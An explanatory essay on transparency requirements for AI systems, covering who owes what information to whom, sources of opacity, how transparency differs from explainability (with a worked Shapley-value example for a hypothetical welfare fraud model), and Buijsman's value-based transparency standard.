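# Transparency requirements for AI systems: the values behind them, who is owed what, and how transparency differs from explainability

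## What it means to ask an AI system to be transparent

Transparency requirements oblige those who build or use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to give information about them to others, such as customers, regulators, the public, or people whose applications the systems have scored. Such duties now appear in laws, technical standards and codes of conduct. *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020) cites a survey of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI in which transparency was the most common principle. Before it was applied to AI, the word spread in the 1990s through anti-corruption campaigns and debates about financial crises, where it meant that outsiders could see what governments and companies were doing. *The ethics of information transparency* (Turilli and Floridi, 2009) points out that computer scientists also use the word in nearly the opposite sense,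 calling a process transparent when the user does not notice it.

Transparency requirements call for information about an AI system and its use to be available to those with a claim to it, in a form they can act on. Nobody can comply with such a requirement until someone specifies which information, people and actions it covers. The answers depend on what an AI system consists of.

### From data to decision

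Most current AI systems are built around a machine-learning model. Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, contrasts machine learning with older programming, in which people write the rules and the computer applies them. A competent reader of an older program's code can in principle work out why it gave the answer it did. In machine learning, the computer derives the rules from data that people supply. The resulting model is a mathematical function that turns facts about a case into an output, such as a score. Its developers chose the data and the training method, but they did not write the function, and they may not be able to say what patterns it has picked up.

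Imagine a city that pays welfare benefits to 20,000 claimants and wants to find fraud. A software company trains a model on records of past claims, some of which investigators had marked as fraudulent. The model scores each claimant's risk of fraud using facts from their file. The welfare office flags the claimants with the highest scores, and a caseworker reviews each flagged file before the city decides whether to stop or reclaim a benefit.

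Whether a claimant loses money depends on the score, the cut-off managers chose, whether a caseworker accepts or overrules the flag, and the city's rules about what happens next, including how a claimant can appeal. Together, the model, people, rules and procedures form a socio-technical system, and what is true of the model may not be true of the whole system. A fairly accurate model can do a lot of damage if caseworkers confirm every flag without opening the file, while an attentive caseworker can catch many of a poor model's mistakes. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, warn against judging the decision process by the accuracy or fairness score of one component, an error that earlier researchers named the "framing trap".

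Even the model's own faults seldom show in its code. Larsson and Heintz note that unfair results usually arise from the relation between the algorithm and its data, which a code review is unlikely to reveal. Amazon's experimental recruitment tool, one of Walmsley's examples, marked down CVs containing words related to women. No programmer had written that rule; the tool learned it from years of applications to the company, most of them from men. The city could have the same problem. If investigators checked one district more closely in the past, the records will show more detected fraud there, and the model may give that district's residents higher scores.

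Three roles recur in discussions of who owes information to whom. The provider, here the software company, develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service. The deployer, here the city, uses the system under its own authority. An affected person is someone subject to a decision made with the system's help, such as any of the 20,000 claimants. Each knows something the others do not. The company knows how it trained the model but may not know what caseworkers do with the scores, and the reverse is true of the city. The claimant knows the circumstances behind an odd-looking file but may not know that a model exists.

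Brännström and colleagues found a gap of this kind in a study of a municipality that was considering a recruitment tool. The tool interviewed applicants by chat and gave recruiters a ranked list. Software scored most applicants, and human evaluators scored a minority. The documentation described when a human would take over, but recruiters could not tell whether a particular score came from software or a person. After the assessment, the provider had to disclose this.

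### A relation with four places

One cannot say whether an AI system is transparent without specifying who discloses what, to whom and for what purpose. In *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022) include three of these four elements: the object, the audience and the purpose. On their account, transparency exists when the information is sufficient for the audience to achieve the purpose. They deliberately leave out the discloser because they regard transparency as a state of affairs, which a leak can bring about against the organisation's will. That seems right for transparency as a state, but a transparency requirement also needs a discloser, because someone has to bear the duty.

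Suppose the council resolves only that "the fraud model shall be transparent". The resolution doesn't specify who must disclose information, so the company and the city can each refer a claimant to the other without breaking any rule. It also doesn't specify what they must disclose, so the city can publish the source code, or a page about its commitment to fairness, and call either one compliance. Nobody can judge whether the information is understandable without knowing who it is for, or whether the city has disclosed enough without knowing what purpose the disclosure should serve.

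Actual checklists have this defect. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) includes an item on making information about a system's functioning, capabilities, limitations and safeguards "accessible to all relevant stakeholders to the degree needed and possible". The item makes clear that organisations should disclose and roughly what, but not which stakeholders are relevant or what they need the information for. Two auditors could both read it correctly and still reach opposite verdicts on the same organisation. Another item on the list is better because it calls for explanations sufficient for people to review, justify or contest a decision, which an auditor can check.

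The form of disclosure also depends on its audience and purpose. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) uses David Heald's earlier distinction between nominal transparency, where an organisation provides information that its audience cannot understand or use, and effective transparency. The paper's own standard for city services is that information must be technically possible to produce, connect to people's lives and give them some way to act. A technical report on the fraud model might satisfy an auditor but provide only nominal transparency to a claimant who has a week to reply to a letter.

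Brännström and colleagues turn the relation into a test. They list the questions that people in each role may legitimately ask, given their rights, duties and responsibilities, and then check whether those people can get answers from the system with the access they have. For the city, such a list might begin as follows.

| Who asks | What they want to know | What they want it for |
|---|---|---|
| A flagged claimant | Whether a model played a part, which facts about them counted, and whether those facts are correct | To correct a mistake or contest a decision |
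| A caseworker | What a high score means, how often it is wrong, and when to disregard it | To review the file instead of merely confirming the flag |
| The council | What the system achieves, whom it burdens, and who approved it | To keep, change or end it, and to answer to voters |
| An auditor | Test results, the origin of the training data, and records of individual cases | To check the statements of the company and the city |
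| A journalist | That the system exists, what it has done to people, and whether the official account holds up | To inform the public |
| A rival vendor | How the model works and which data make it effective | To build a competing product |

No single document would serve everyone, because the claimant asks about one case and the council asks about all 20,000. The vendor may want answers as badly as the claimant does, but that does not entitle it to them. The test cannot establish which questions are legitimate, as Brännström and colleagues acknowledge. Someone has to argue for their legitimacy on legal or moral grounds.

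Access also affects which questions people think to ask. In one example from the recruitment case, a rejected applicant imagines a single AI interviewer who weighed up the whole conversation, when the tool scored each answer separately afterwards, and so would not know what to challenge. An appeals assessor can see the answers and scores, and may notice that competent answers received low marks, but cannot find out whether a person or a program gave those marks.

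### Three sources of opacity

Opacity is the lack of knowledge about a system. In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, which call for different remedies. Much of the later work, including that of Hayes and colleagues, starts from her distinction.

Secrecy is the simplest form of opacity. A company may guard its model as a trade secret, a city may fear that fraudsters would adapt to the model if they knew how it worked, or neither may have told claimants that they are scored. Disclosure would remove this kind of opacity because someone has the information and can share it, though whether they should is a separate question.

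Lack of expertise is harder to remedy. Most people cannot read code or a statistical evaluation, and giving them more technical material will not help. A plain account may help, as may an adviser who can interpret the material for them. Public education is the other common proposal, but a claimant who must learn statistics to defend a benefit is not much better off than one who was told nothing. In *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues (2023) also warn that relying on "AI literacy" can shift the work of scrutiny from authorities and companies to individuals. They point to online privacy notices, which most consumers do not understand and many disregard because there is so much to read.

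The third source is the complexity of the model itself. A model may contain millions of interdependent numerical values, and even if the company published all of them, its own engineers might not be able to say why a particular claimant scored high. The company would need a technical remedy, either a simpler model or one of the explanation methods that researchers have developed for complex ones.

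Some questions about a complex model can still be answered. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whom Hayes and colleagues discuss, calls a process opaque to a person who does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", and Claus Beisbart adds that which elements are relevant depends on the aim of the inquiry. The council wants to know how often the model flags honest people. To find out, it needs test results and records of how reviews ended, which the city can publish however complex the model is.

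Another obstacle, which Burrell's division does not obviously cover, is that the information may never have existed. Before the municipality that Brännström and colleagues studied used any AI, its recruiters and managers drew up shortlists in meetings without formally recording their reasons. A duty to disclose cannot recover reasons that nobody wrote down, so a duty to keep records has to come first. The municipality has since introduced a record-keeping duty for its informal decisions.

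### A condition for other values

Even if the city removed every obstacle that disclosure can remove, it would not necessarily have done something good. Turilli and Floridi argue that information transparency is a "pro-ethical condition", which can enable or impair ethical principles, rather than an ethical principle in itself. Disclosure can be ethically neutral, as when an operating system tells its user that new e-mail has arrived. They conclude that its moral importance must come from its effect on principles that matter in themselves.

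Transparency supports other principles in two ways. Some principles depend on information. People cannot hold an official to account without knowing what the official did, and they cannot give informed consent without information. Safety can depend on information too, as when Ford recalled 13 million Firestone tyres that were prone to blow-outs. Other principles, such as privacy, anonymity and copyright, limit who may see or use information. Disclosure supports these principles when it tells people what the limits are, as when a consent form states who will see a patient's records.

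The same relations explain how disclosure can do harm. False, partial, inappropriate or excessive information can impair the principles that good information would enable. Turilli and Floridi cite the misleading accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. If the city published the names of everyone it had flagged, it would expose honest claimants to suspicion and do little for accountability. On this view, organisations must weigh the consequences case by case, because neither full disclosure nor complete secrecy is a safe rule.

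The first step of the argument is open to doubt. Telling a stranger the correct time has hardly any moral weight either, yet many people count honesty as a moral principle. Patrick Lee Plaisance, whom Hayes and colleagues quote, describes transparent behaviour as forthright communication with people who have a legitimate stake in the outcome, which sounds like something one owes them whatever the consequences. Hayes and colleagues reply, in effect, that this describes openness, an attitude of people and organisations, whereas transparency is a state in which an audience can get and understand what it needs. Given this distinction, both views can hold. The city may owe its claimants honesty as a matter of principle, but honesty does not determine which of the many true statements about the model it should send them. That choice depends on what the statements are for, and on this point Turilli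 and Floridi's position survives the objection.

Their second claim, about content, is that information is the product of work on data, and an organisation should disclose how it did that work. Otherwise nobody can check whether the result is accurate and fair. Suppose the city reports what share of flagged claimants had committed fraud. The figure means little unless readers know whether the city counted people as fraudulent when they repaid the money only to avoid a dispute. If software does part of the work, a description of only the staff's procedures is incomplete.

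Turilli and Floridi leave the choice of what to disclose to judgement in each case. A value-based approach, in the broad sense, first settles which value the disclosure is meant to serve and then derives the content from that value. Brännström and colleagues quote the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who makes a similar point about rights. Someone with a right to correct errors must be able to see them, and someone with a right against discrimination must be able to see which factors the decision-maker used.

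This changes what counts as compliance for the city. If the aim is to respect claimants' autonomy, the city has to tell a flagged claimant which recorded facts counted and how to correct them. A report on the model's average accuracy does not help someone whose file lists the wrong income. If the aim is accountability to the council, the council needs to know who approved the cut-off and whether the system wrongly flags claimants in one district more often than in another, which letters to individual claimants will not show. Values can also conflict. An auditor who tests for ethnic bias may need data on claimants' ethnicity, which the city must protect for privacy reasons. Sometimes the city can resolve the conflict by limiting who sees the data, so that the auditor examines the records in confidence and the public sees only totals.

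## Why transparency is not the same as explainability

A claimant flagged by a city's model and a councillor may both say they want transparency but mean different things. The claimant wants the reasons for one output, while the councillor wants to know whether the city should be using the model at all.

Explainability is the degree to which someone can give a person the reasons for a system's particular outputs. It mainly supports decisions made with the model. For example, a caseworker who knows why a file scored high can better decide whether to accept or overrule the flag. Transparency concerns the socio-technical system as a whole, and is meant to establish whether the city may use it. The two overlap, because the council should hear how well anyone can explain the outputs. But explaining the output for each of the 20,000 claimants would still not answer the councillor's question.

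### Where different definitions draw the line

Some writers use these words differently. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel divides transparency into three kinds of knowledge about a computer program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data.

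Creel argues that people can have any one of these without the others. Cosmologists knew which calculation two standard software packages were supposed to perform, yet nobody noticed errors in the code until a research team compared the packages' results. An engineer may be able to trace every step of a small neural network and still not know what rule it has learned. Biased data, such as the city's uneven record of past investigations, is a problem of the run, and examining the algorithm or the code would not reveal it.

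All three kinds concern the computer system, and Creel deliberately considers only what skilled people can know about it. The scheme does not cover the cut-off, the caseworkers or the appeal procedure. Run transparency is closest to explainability because it concerns a single occasion, but a complete record of a run might contain every number without giving a reason that a claimant would recognise. *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* (2022) describes a related ambiguity. Some writers treat transparency as a property of a system, while others treat it as depending on what particular people know about the system.

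Walmsley distinguishes outward transparency from functional transparency. Outward transparency means that developers are open about their purposes and values, describe honestly what the system can do, and tell people when they are dealing with a machine. Functional transparency concerns the system's inner workings, so Walmsley's use of the term is broader than Creel's. It comes in two forms, "type" and "token". Courts in several US states have used COMPAS, a commercial tool that calculates a risk of reoffending from 137 questions, in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. A prisoner who asks how COMPAS weighs answers about family against answers about education is asking for type transparency. A prisoner who asks why COMPAS gave them a score of 80% is asking for token transparency, which is another name for explainability.

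Someone who knows the tool's general weights and the prisoner's answers can usually work out the reasons for the score. But the reasons for one score may not reveal how the tool treats everyone else, since a few extreme answers may account for it. This difference matters most for discrimination. Walmsley cites an analysis by Julia Angwin and colleagues, who found that among people who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS labelled African Americans high-risk almost twice as often as white people. The company kept its formula secret, but the pattern was visible in the statistics. Explaining one score would probably not have exposed it, since people can usually find a plausible defence of a single decision.

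European policy documents treat explainability as part of transparency. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines whose transparency requirement, which the research project PANELFIT reproduces, has three parts. Under traceability, organisations should document the data, the algorithms and the system's decisions, so that someone can find out why a decision was wrong. Under explainability, people should be able to understand and trace those decisions. Under communication, organisations should tell people that they are dealing with an AI system and inform users of its capabilities and limits. The group's idea of explainability extends well beyond single outputs to an organisation's design choices, its reasons for deploying a system and how far the system shapes its decisions, so under the guidelines the councillor is also asking for an explanation.

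The EU AI Act's *Recital 27*, part of the introductory text that guides how the law is interpreted, summarises these guidelines. It defines transparency as allowing "appropriate traceability and explainability", making people aware that they are interacting with AI, and informing deployers of the system's capabilities and limitations and affected people of their rights. The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability*, teaching material from Britain's national institute for data science and AI, likewise treats a model's interpretability as part of transparency.

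The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats transparency, explainability and interpretability as distinct characteristics that support each other. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's framework for managing AI risk, transparency can answer "what happened" in a system, explainability "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability "why" it did so, including what the decision means to the user. These labels can mislead, because NIST suggests improving interpretability by describing why a system made a particular prediction, which most other writers would call explaining it. NIST had defined the terms differently in its *Draft Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), where transparency meant that a system's output was sufficient to evaluate compliance. The agency is revising the framework again.

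Whether explainability counts as part of transparency has practical consequences. If it does, a city that cannot explain its model's scores has failed a transparency requirement, however much it publishes about error rates. The city then has a reason to choose a simpler model, but it may also be tempted to buy explanation software and present the results as transparency. If the two are separate, explanations cannot replace error rates, but a law that requires only transparency may leave the claimant without reasons. Either definition can work as long as nobody treats explainability as the whole of transparency. Recital 27 does not support that mistake, since it lists explainability alongside several other things. A council drafting its own rule could avoid the dispute by listing the information it wants without using either term.

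### Two ways to explain a score

A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output, produced afterwards by a separate method. The method feeds inputs to the model and observes the outputs, without examining the model's internals. Counterfactual explanations and Shapley values are two common kinds.

A real fraud model would use many facts, but a simplified one with two is enough to show the arithmetic. Let A be 1 if a claimant's income changed during the past year and 0 if it did not. Let B be 1 if the claimant moved house and 0 otherwise. Half of all claimants have A, half have B, and the two are independent of each other. The model is

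$$\text{score} = 0.10 + 0.30A + 0.20B + 0.25AB$$

The last term adds 0.25 only for claimants who have both. Such a claimant scores 0.85.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have produced a different result. This claimant would have scored 0.40 without the house move and 0.30 without the change of income. If the cut-off lies between 0.40 and 0.85, the city can truthfully tell her that it would not have flagged her if she had stayed at her old address, or that it would not have flagged her if her income had stayed the same. Either explanation is short and easy to follow, and the city can give it without revealing the formula.

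Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings according to what each player contributes. SHAP, a widely used software package, applies the idea to models by treating the facts as the players and the gap between this claimant's score and the average as the winnings. The average is 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.0625 = 0.4125, so the gap is 0.4375.

The method divides it by adding the facts one at a time and recording how much each changes the expected score. Claimants with A average 0.625 when B varies as it does among claimants generally, and claimants with B average 0.575. Because of the extra term for having both, the change recorded for each fact depends on the order, so the method averages over the possible orders.

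| Order | Added by A (income) | Added by B (move) |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.625 − 0.4125 = 0.2125 | 0.85 − 0.625 = 0.225 |
| B, then A | 0.85 − 0.575 = 0.275 | 0.575 − 0.4125 = 0.1625 |
| Average | 0.24375 | 0.19375 |

The two shares add up to 0.4375, as they should. For a model with *d* facts, the share of fact *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

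Here *F* is the full set of facts, *S* is a group of facts already taken into account, and *v(S)* is the expected score given that group. The fraction weights each group as if the facts were equally likely to be considered in any order. An exact calculation for *d* facts covers 2<sup>*d*</sup> groups, or more than a million for 20 facts, so software often estimates the shares.

The shares also depend on the comparison. If the comparison is with a claimant with neither fact, who scores 0.10, the income change gets 0.425 and the move gets 0.325. If it is with a claimant whose income changed but who did not move, the income change gets nothing and the move gets the whole difference of 0.45. The arithmetic is correct in both cases. The choice also matters in practice. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differ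 in what they substitute for a fact not yet taken into account. A version that substituted zeros ranked the facts differently from versions that drew on the data.

Readers can easily misuse a correct share. The claimant might subtract the move's 0.19375 from 0.85 and conclude that she would have scored about 0.66 if she had not moved. She would actually have scored 0.40, because she would also have lost the extra 0.25 for having both facts. The shares divide that 0.25 between the two facts, so a reader can't tell from the shares alone that it exists.

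### What an exact explanation leaves out

With only two facts, the city can calculate the shares exactly and send them to the claimant along with both counterfactuals. She may find something useful at once, for instance that her file records a move she never made. But she would still not know:

- how often the model is wrong. A score of 0.85 does not mean that 85 in 100 such claimants committed fraud. To find the real proportion, someone has to check past scores against the outcomes of investigations.
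- whether honest people in one district, or of one ethnic background, get high scores more often than others.
- where the weights came from. They may reflect past investigators' habits as much as claimants' conduct.
- who chose the cut-off, who makes the final decision, and how often that person overrules the model.
- how to appeal, by what date, and whether the city will keep paying her in the meantime.

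A better explanation method would not supply the missing error rates or appeal procedure, because neither can be derived from the model's formula. Shapley values explain how one score came to differ from a chosen comparison, whereas error rates depend on outcomes across many cases and the appeal procedure is in the city's rules.

### Systems with one, both or neither

If transparency and explainability are different, a system should be able to have either without the other. Suppose the city uses a large neural network whose individual scores nobody can explain. The city publishes the network's error rates for each district, the origin of the training data, the cut-off, the results of caseworkers' reviews and the outcomes of appeals, and it admits that it cannot explain particular scores. The council has what it needs to decide whether to keep the system. A flagged claimant knows that a model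 scored her and how to object, but not why she scored high. Whether proven accuracy could excuse the missing explanation is a separate dispute.

Now suppose the city uses the two-fact formula and shows caseworkers the exact shares for every file, but tells nobody outside the office that the model exists. The caseworkers can explain every score, but the council cannot supervise the system and claimants cannot ask about their scores, because neither knows about the model.

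The city could also publish the formula and its test results, and put the shares in every letter. This would make the system both transparent and explainable, but as NIST notes, a transparent system may still be inaccurate or unfair. The formula might flag many honest people who had changed jobs and moved house, but the council could at least find that out.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what can happen when a system is neither transparent nor explainable. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) describes how the tax authorities' algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children ended up in foster care. People who tried to challenge the system were told that officials could not access its inputs, and some officials reportedly defended decisions "because the algorithm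 said so". Reasons for each decision might have helped a family correct its own file, but someone would have had to compare many files to see that the algorithm was singling out people with a migration background.

### What explanations do for people who use models

Explanations are supposed to help people make decisions with a model, but earlier experiments produced conflicting results. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) did a meta-analysis of explainable AI's usefulness because some studies reported better decisions with explanations and others reported negligible effects. The choice of task may account for part of the disagreement. If a model is much more accurate than the people using it, anything that persuades them to follow it will improve their results, whether or not they understand it.

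Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, set three tests for a good explanation: it should improve people's understanding of the model, help them recognise when the model is uncertain, and lead them to trust it when they should and not otherwise. They ran randomised experiments on four common explanation methods, in which participants predicted either whether a defendant would reoffend or what kind of trees covered a piece of land. People knew little about the forest task, and many of the explanations passed none of the three tests there. Explanations that showed each fact's contribution did better on the reoffending task, where people felt more knowledgeable. These results count against the hope that explanations will make up for a lack of expertise.

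People may also think they have understood more than they have. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. For example, people feel sure they know how a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion among people without technical training, first in moderated sessions with 40 participants and then in a study with 107 online workers. Participants played private lenders and saw 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default and shading that showed the Shapley value of every fact. The predictions came from 100 decision trees voting together, which is too complicated to follow by eye. Participants had to work out the model's general behavior from the individual cases, and they rated their understanding lower after the researchers tested it. Such a test can reveal mistakes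 like that of the claimant who subtracts one share from her score.

The 2026 experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues comes closest to the city's situation. Its 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews using five datasets, one of them made up of real financial transactions. They saw the model's score, usually with a bar chart of Shapley values and written reasons based on them, but sometimes with no explanation. They then judged whether the case was risky and rated their confidence. None of the eight versions of Shapley values made the judgements more accurate, but explanations consistently made participants more confident. The measures developers commonly use to rank explanations, such as how few facts each one concentrates on, did not predict which explanations people would find clear or useful.

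The researchers see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. The experiment drew its many reviews from few participants and tested only one family of explanations, so another kind might still help. But it gives the city good reason not to treat a bar chart on the caseworker's screen as evidence that human review works, because the chart could make a caseworker more confident in confirming a wrong flag. Better evidence would be the number of wrong flags caseworkers catch with and without the chart, which is information about the whole system.

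In all three experiments, the participants used a model to judge someone or something else, and none of them was the person whose benefit was at stake. A claimant may need an explanation only to spot an incorrect address, which is much easier than predicting fraud. The results therefore count against relying on explanations to improve caseworkers' decisions, but they provide little evidence about whether claimants should receive reasons.

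### Who controls the explanation

An explanation can also mislead because of who writes it. Busuioc and colleagues, writing about the draft AI Act, distinguish disclosure, in which outsiders can see documents, data or code, from communication, in which an organisation describes what it still keeps hidden. They give the European Central Bank as an example from outside AI. When pressed to be more open, the bank argued that transparency meant structuring information so that the public could understand it, and it resisted giving access to the raw material.

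Their argument starts from the premise that people need reliable information to hold an organisation accountable, so the organisation should not control everything they see. With post hoc explanations, the provider usually builds both the model and the explanation method, and has an interest in how both look. Different methods, or the same method used by different developers, can identify different facts as decisive. Because the method works without examining the model's internals, the provider can offer explanations in the name of transparency while keeping the model secret. Disclosing the model then begins to seem unnecessary, although outsiders cannot check whether the explanations are good without it.

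Busuioc and colleagues also rely on an argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. If an explanation model matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original, so a simpler explanation model must be wrong somewhere. This applies most directly to methods such as LIME, which Creel describes as fitting a simple linear formula to a complex model's outputs around one case. A similar doubt arises when a language model writes out reasons for its answer, because those reasons are another output and may not describe the computation behind the answer.

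Exact Shapley values are less open to Rudin's objection, because they add up to the real difference between two scores. But the worry about control remains, because the city can choose whom to compare the claimant with. If it would rather not discuss how it treats changes of income, it can choose someone whose income also changed and, without telling her anything false, attribute the entire difference in their scores to the house move.

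The freedom to choose among true explanations matters more when the parties want different things. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023) reports a talk in which Ulrike Luxburg distinguished cooperative settings, where the giver and the user of an explanation both want the most accurate one, from adversarial settings. A company's engineers are in a cooperative setting when they look for faults in their own model. A city defending its decision against a claimant who has lost her benefit is in an adversarial one, and it can choose the true explanation that best helps it win the dispute.

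Critics of disclosure reply that it informs very few people. Joshua Kroll and colleagues, whom Busuioc and colleagues quote, argue that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient, and that it may expose private information or help people cheat. Other critics say that finding the relevant facts in a full disclosure is like looking for a needle in a haystack. The critics are surely right about the claimant.

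Busuioc and colleagues respond that the claimant does not have to read the disclosed material herself. Journalists, researchers and campaigners can examine it and act as "fire alarms" that alert courts, parliaments and regulators. The COMPAS case partly supports this, since a handful of analysts brought the racial disparity to the public's attention. But they used scores and outcomes, without the formula, which suggests that data on results may often be more useful to outsiders than code. Access to the model becomes important when outsiders want to know what causes a disparity, since without it they can only guess.

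Fire alarms also depend on somebody taking an interest, and journalists may never look into a mid-sized city's fraud model. The city could instead give an independent auditor confidential access to the model to recalculate a sample of the explanations the city sends out. With the two-fact formula, this would take a few minutes per letter, and the auditor would immediately see which comparison the city had chosen.

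## What value-based transparency requires to be disclosed

An auditor who recalculates the city's explanations can tell the council whether the letters to claimants are accurate, but judging whether the city should use the model at all requires looking at the whole system. In 2024 the philosopher Stefan Buijsman proposed a standard for making that judgement, called value-based transparency. It requires an organisation to disclose which values it designed a system to serve and how far the system realises them in practice.

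To compare this standard with its rivals, suppose that 400 of the city's 20,000 claimants are committing fraud. The other 19,600 are honest, with 14,700 in group A and 4,900 in group B, and the groups might differ in district or ethnic background. The model wrongly flags 294 people in each group, which is 2% of the honest claimants in group A and 6% of those in group B. Caseworkers review the flagged files and clear some of these people, but the city still wrongly accuses 147 in group A (1%) and 245 in group B (5%). An honest person in group B is therefore three times as likely to be flagged as one in group A, and five times as likely to be accused. Of the 392 people wrongly accused, 98 object and 49 of them succeed.

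### From legitimacy to three requirements

Buijsman starts from the idea that people need information about a system to judge whether its use is legitimate, meaning a morally acceptable way to make decisions about them. Philosophers disagree about what makes a procedure legitimate, so he asks what supporters of each main theory would need to know.

On consent theories, a procedure is legitimate if the people subject to it agree to it, or would agree under suitable conditions. Buijsman argues that they would be agreeing to the whole decision-making process, since a model's output rarely becomes a decision by itself. In one pilot, emergency operators ignored a system for detecting cardiac arrest in phone calls, so its accuracy made no difference to callers. Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento showed in 2018 that individually fair components can produce unfair results together, and that unfair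 components can combine into a fair system. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) reports a related criticism by Xiang and Raji that research on procedural fairness in machine learning has focused too narrowly on algorithms and should examine the system around them. People asked for their consent would also want to know how the procedure will affect them and whether it takes account of their views and needs.

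Outcome theories require less disclosure. For a utilitarian such as Ken Binmore, legitimacy depends on a procedure's actual effects. John Rawls's imperfect procedural justice is similar in one respect, because a criminal trial counts as just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. Supporters of these theories need to know the effects of the whole system, including what staff do. On purely procedural theories, such as Fabienne Peter's account of democratic legitimacy, the process must be fair whatever its outcomes. Supporters of purely procedural theories would look at how the whole system includes people.

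Buijsman concludes that disclosure should cover the whole socio-technical system, show the system's impact, and show how people are heard and considered. Only the consent theories support all three requirements, but he doesn't think a disclosure standard has to settle the dispute between theories. It can give each side the information it needs to reach its own verdict. That seems right, because a utilitarian councillor loses nothing if the report also describes the objection procedure.

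The third requirement has the least secure basis, because Buijsman supports it partly with studies of what people regard as fair. People can regard an unjust procedure as fair, especially if nobody tells them its error rates. Buijsman links perceived fairness to actual fairness by assuming that people would not consent to a procedure they thought unfair. He also draws on the philosophers Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie, who argue that officials treat citizens as moral equals when they listen to them and show concern for their welfare. Their argument gives a reason to hear claimants that does not depend on what the studies found.

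### What the studies of fair procedure found

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began this line of research in the 1970s. Meyerson and Mackenzie's review finds that people are more satisfied with a decision when they think the procedure was fair, even if they lost. They judge the procedure less by its accuracy than by how the authorities treated them. They care particularly about having a chance to be heard, which researchers call "voice", and about the decision-makers' willingness to consider their needs, called "benevolence".

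For algorithms, Buijsman relies on two studies. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) brought 71 people into a laboratory in 23 groups and gave each group food and drinks to divide. Participants stated how much they wanted each item, an algorithm proposed a division, and they took their share home. They rated the division's fairness on a seven-point scale three times: straight after the algorithm proposed it, after seeing an explanation of the rule and a table of everyone's preferences and shares, and after a chance to try out other divisions, discuss them and agree on a change.

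All participants' average rating of their own share fell from 5.4 to 5.2 after the explanations, then rose to 6.0 after the chance to change the result. Their average rating of the group's result rose from 4.8 to 5.0 and then to 5.9. Only about a fifth of the groups changed anything. In interviews, participants said that knowing the rule did not by itself make the result seem fair, although the researchers had no separate rating for that step.

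Buijsman thinks voice and benevolence explain the higher final ratings, but he concedes that participants may instead have discovered, by trying alternatives, that the algorithm had already found the best division. In that case they were judging the outcome, and 17 of them described something like this. The set-up also differs greatly from a welfare office. Every group went through the stages in the same order, the most valuable items cost about five dollars, and participants decided for themselves. They could also change the result, which is much more than being heard.

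Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, ran nine online surveys with 384 to 538 respondents each. Respondents read short descriptions of company decisions on matters such as hiring, insurance claims and music playlists, and rated their legitimacy from −100 to +100. In a survey that varied only the type of decision and its outcome, a bad outcome lowered the rating by 44 points. Basing a decision partly on race lowered the rating by roughly 40 to 47 points, compared with using people's online activity.

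The right to appeal made less difference. An appeal to a review board added 5 to 8 points over a bare notice that a computer had made the decision. In surveys where some decisions rested on race or the day of the week, the appeal added less than 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Impact assessments, which many regulators favour, did slightly worse than the bare notice in every survey that included them.

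These results support Buijsman's view that people care about the reasons behind a decision as well as its outcome. They give weaker support to the importance of voice, since an appeal had a small effect compared with a bad outcome. Buijsman also cautions that respondents saw single decisions, so they may have objected to the use of race because they expected it to cause more mistakes overall. He does not think the studies of algorithms settle the matter, and relies mainly on the older research on courts and other authorities.

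### A register entry without results

Many public bodies describe how they built a system but say little about how well it works. Buijsman gives an example from Amsterdam, where residents may let their homes to tourists for at most 30 nights a year. The city used a model to decide which reports of illegal letting inspectors should investigate first, and described the model in a public register.

In the April 2024 version that Buijsman examined, the section on performance explained that the model averaged many decision trees and could approximate reality quite well, but it gave no error rate. It added that the model might fit its training data too closely, so the developers had studied how many layers the trees should have. The city named Shapley values as its method of explanation and a software toolkit for testing bias, and it had trained inspectors and written instructions to keep them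 from trusting the model too much, but again it gave no results.

Buijsman objects that the passage on performance could equally describe a model with 60% accuracy or one with 99%. Naming a bias toolkit is just as uninformative, because the toolkit contains several measures that can conflict. Readers have to trust that the developers saw good results. The city's latest version, the Algorithm Register's *Enforcing illegal holiday rentals*, dates from September 2025, lists the model as out of use and still includes no results.

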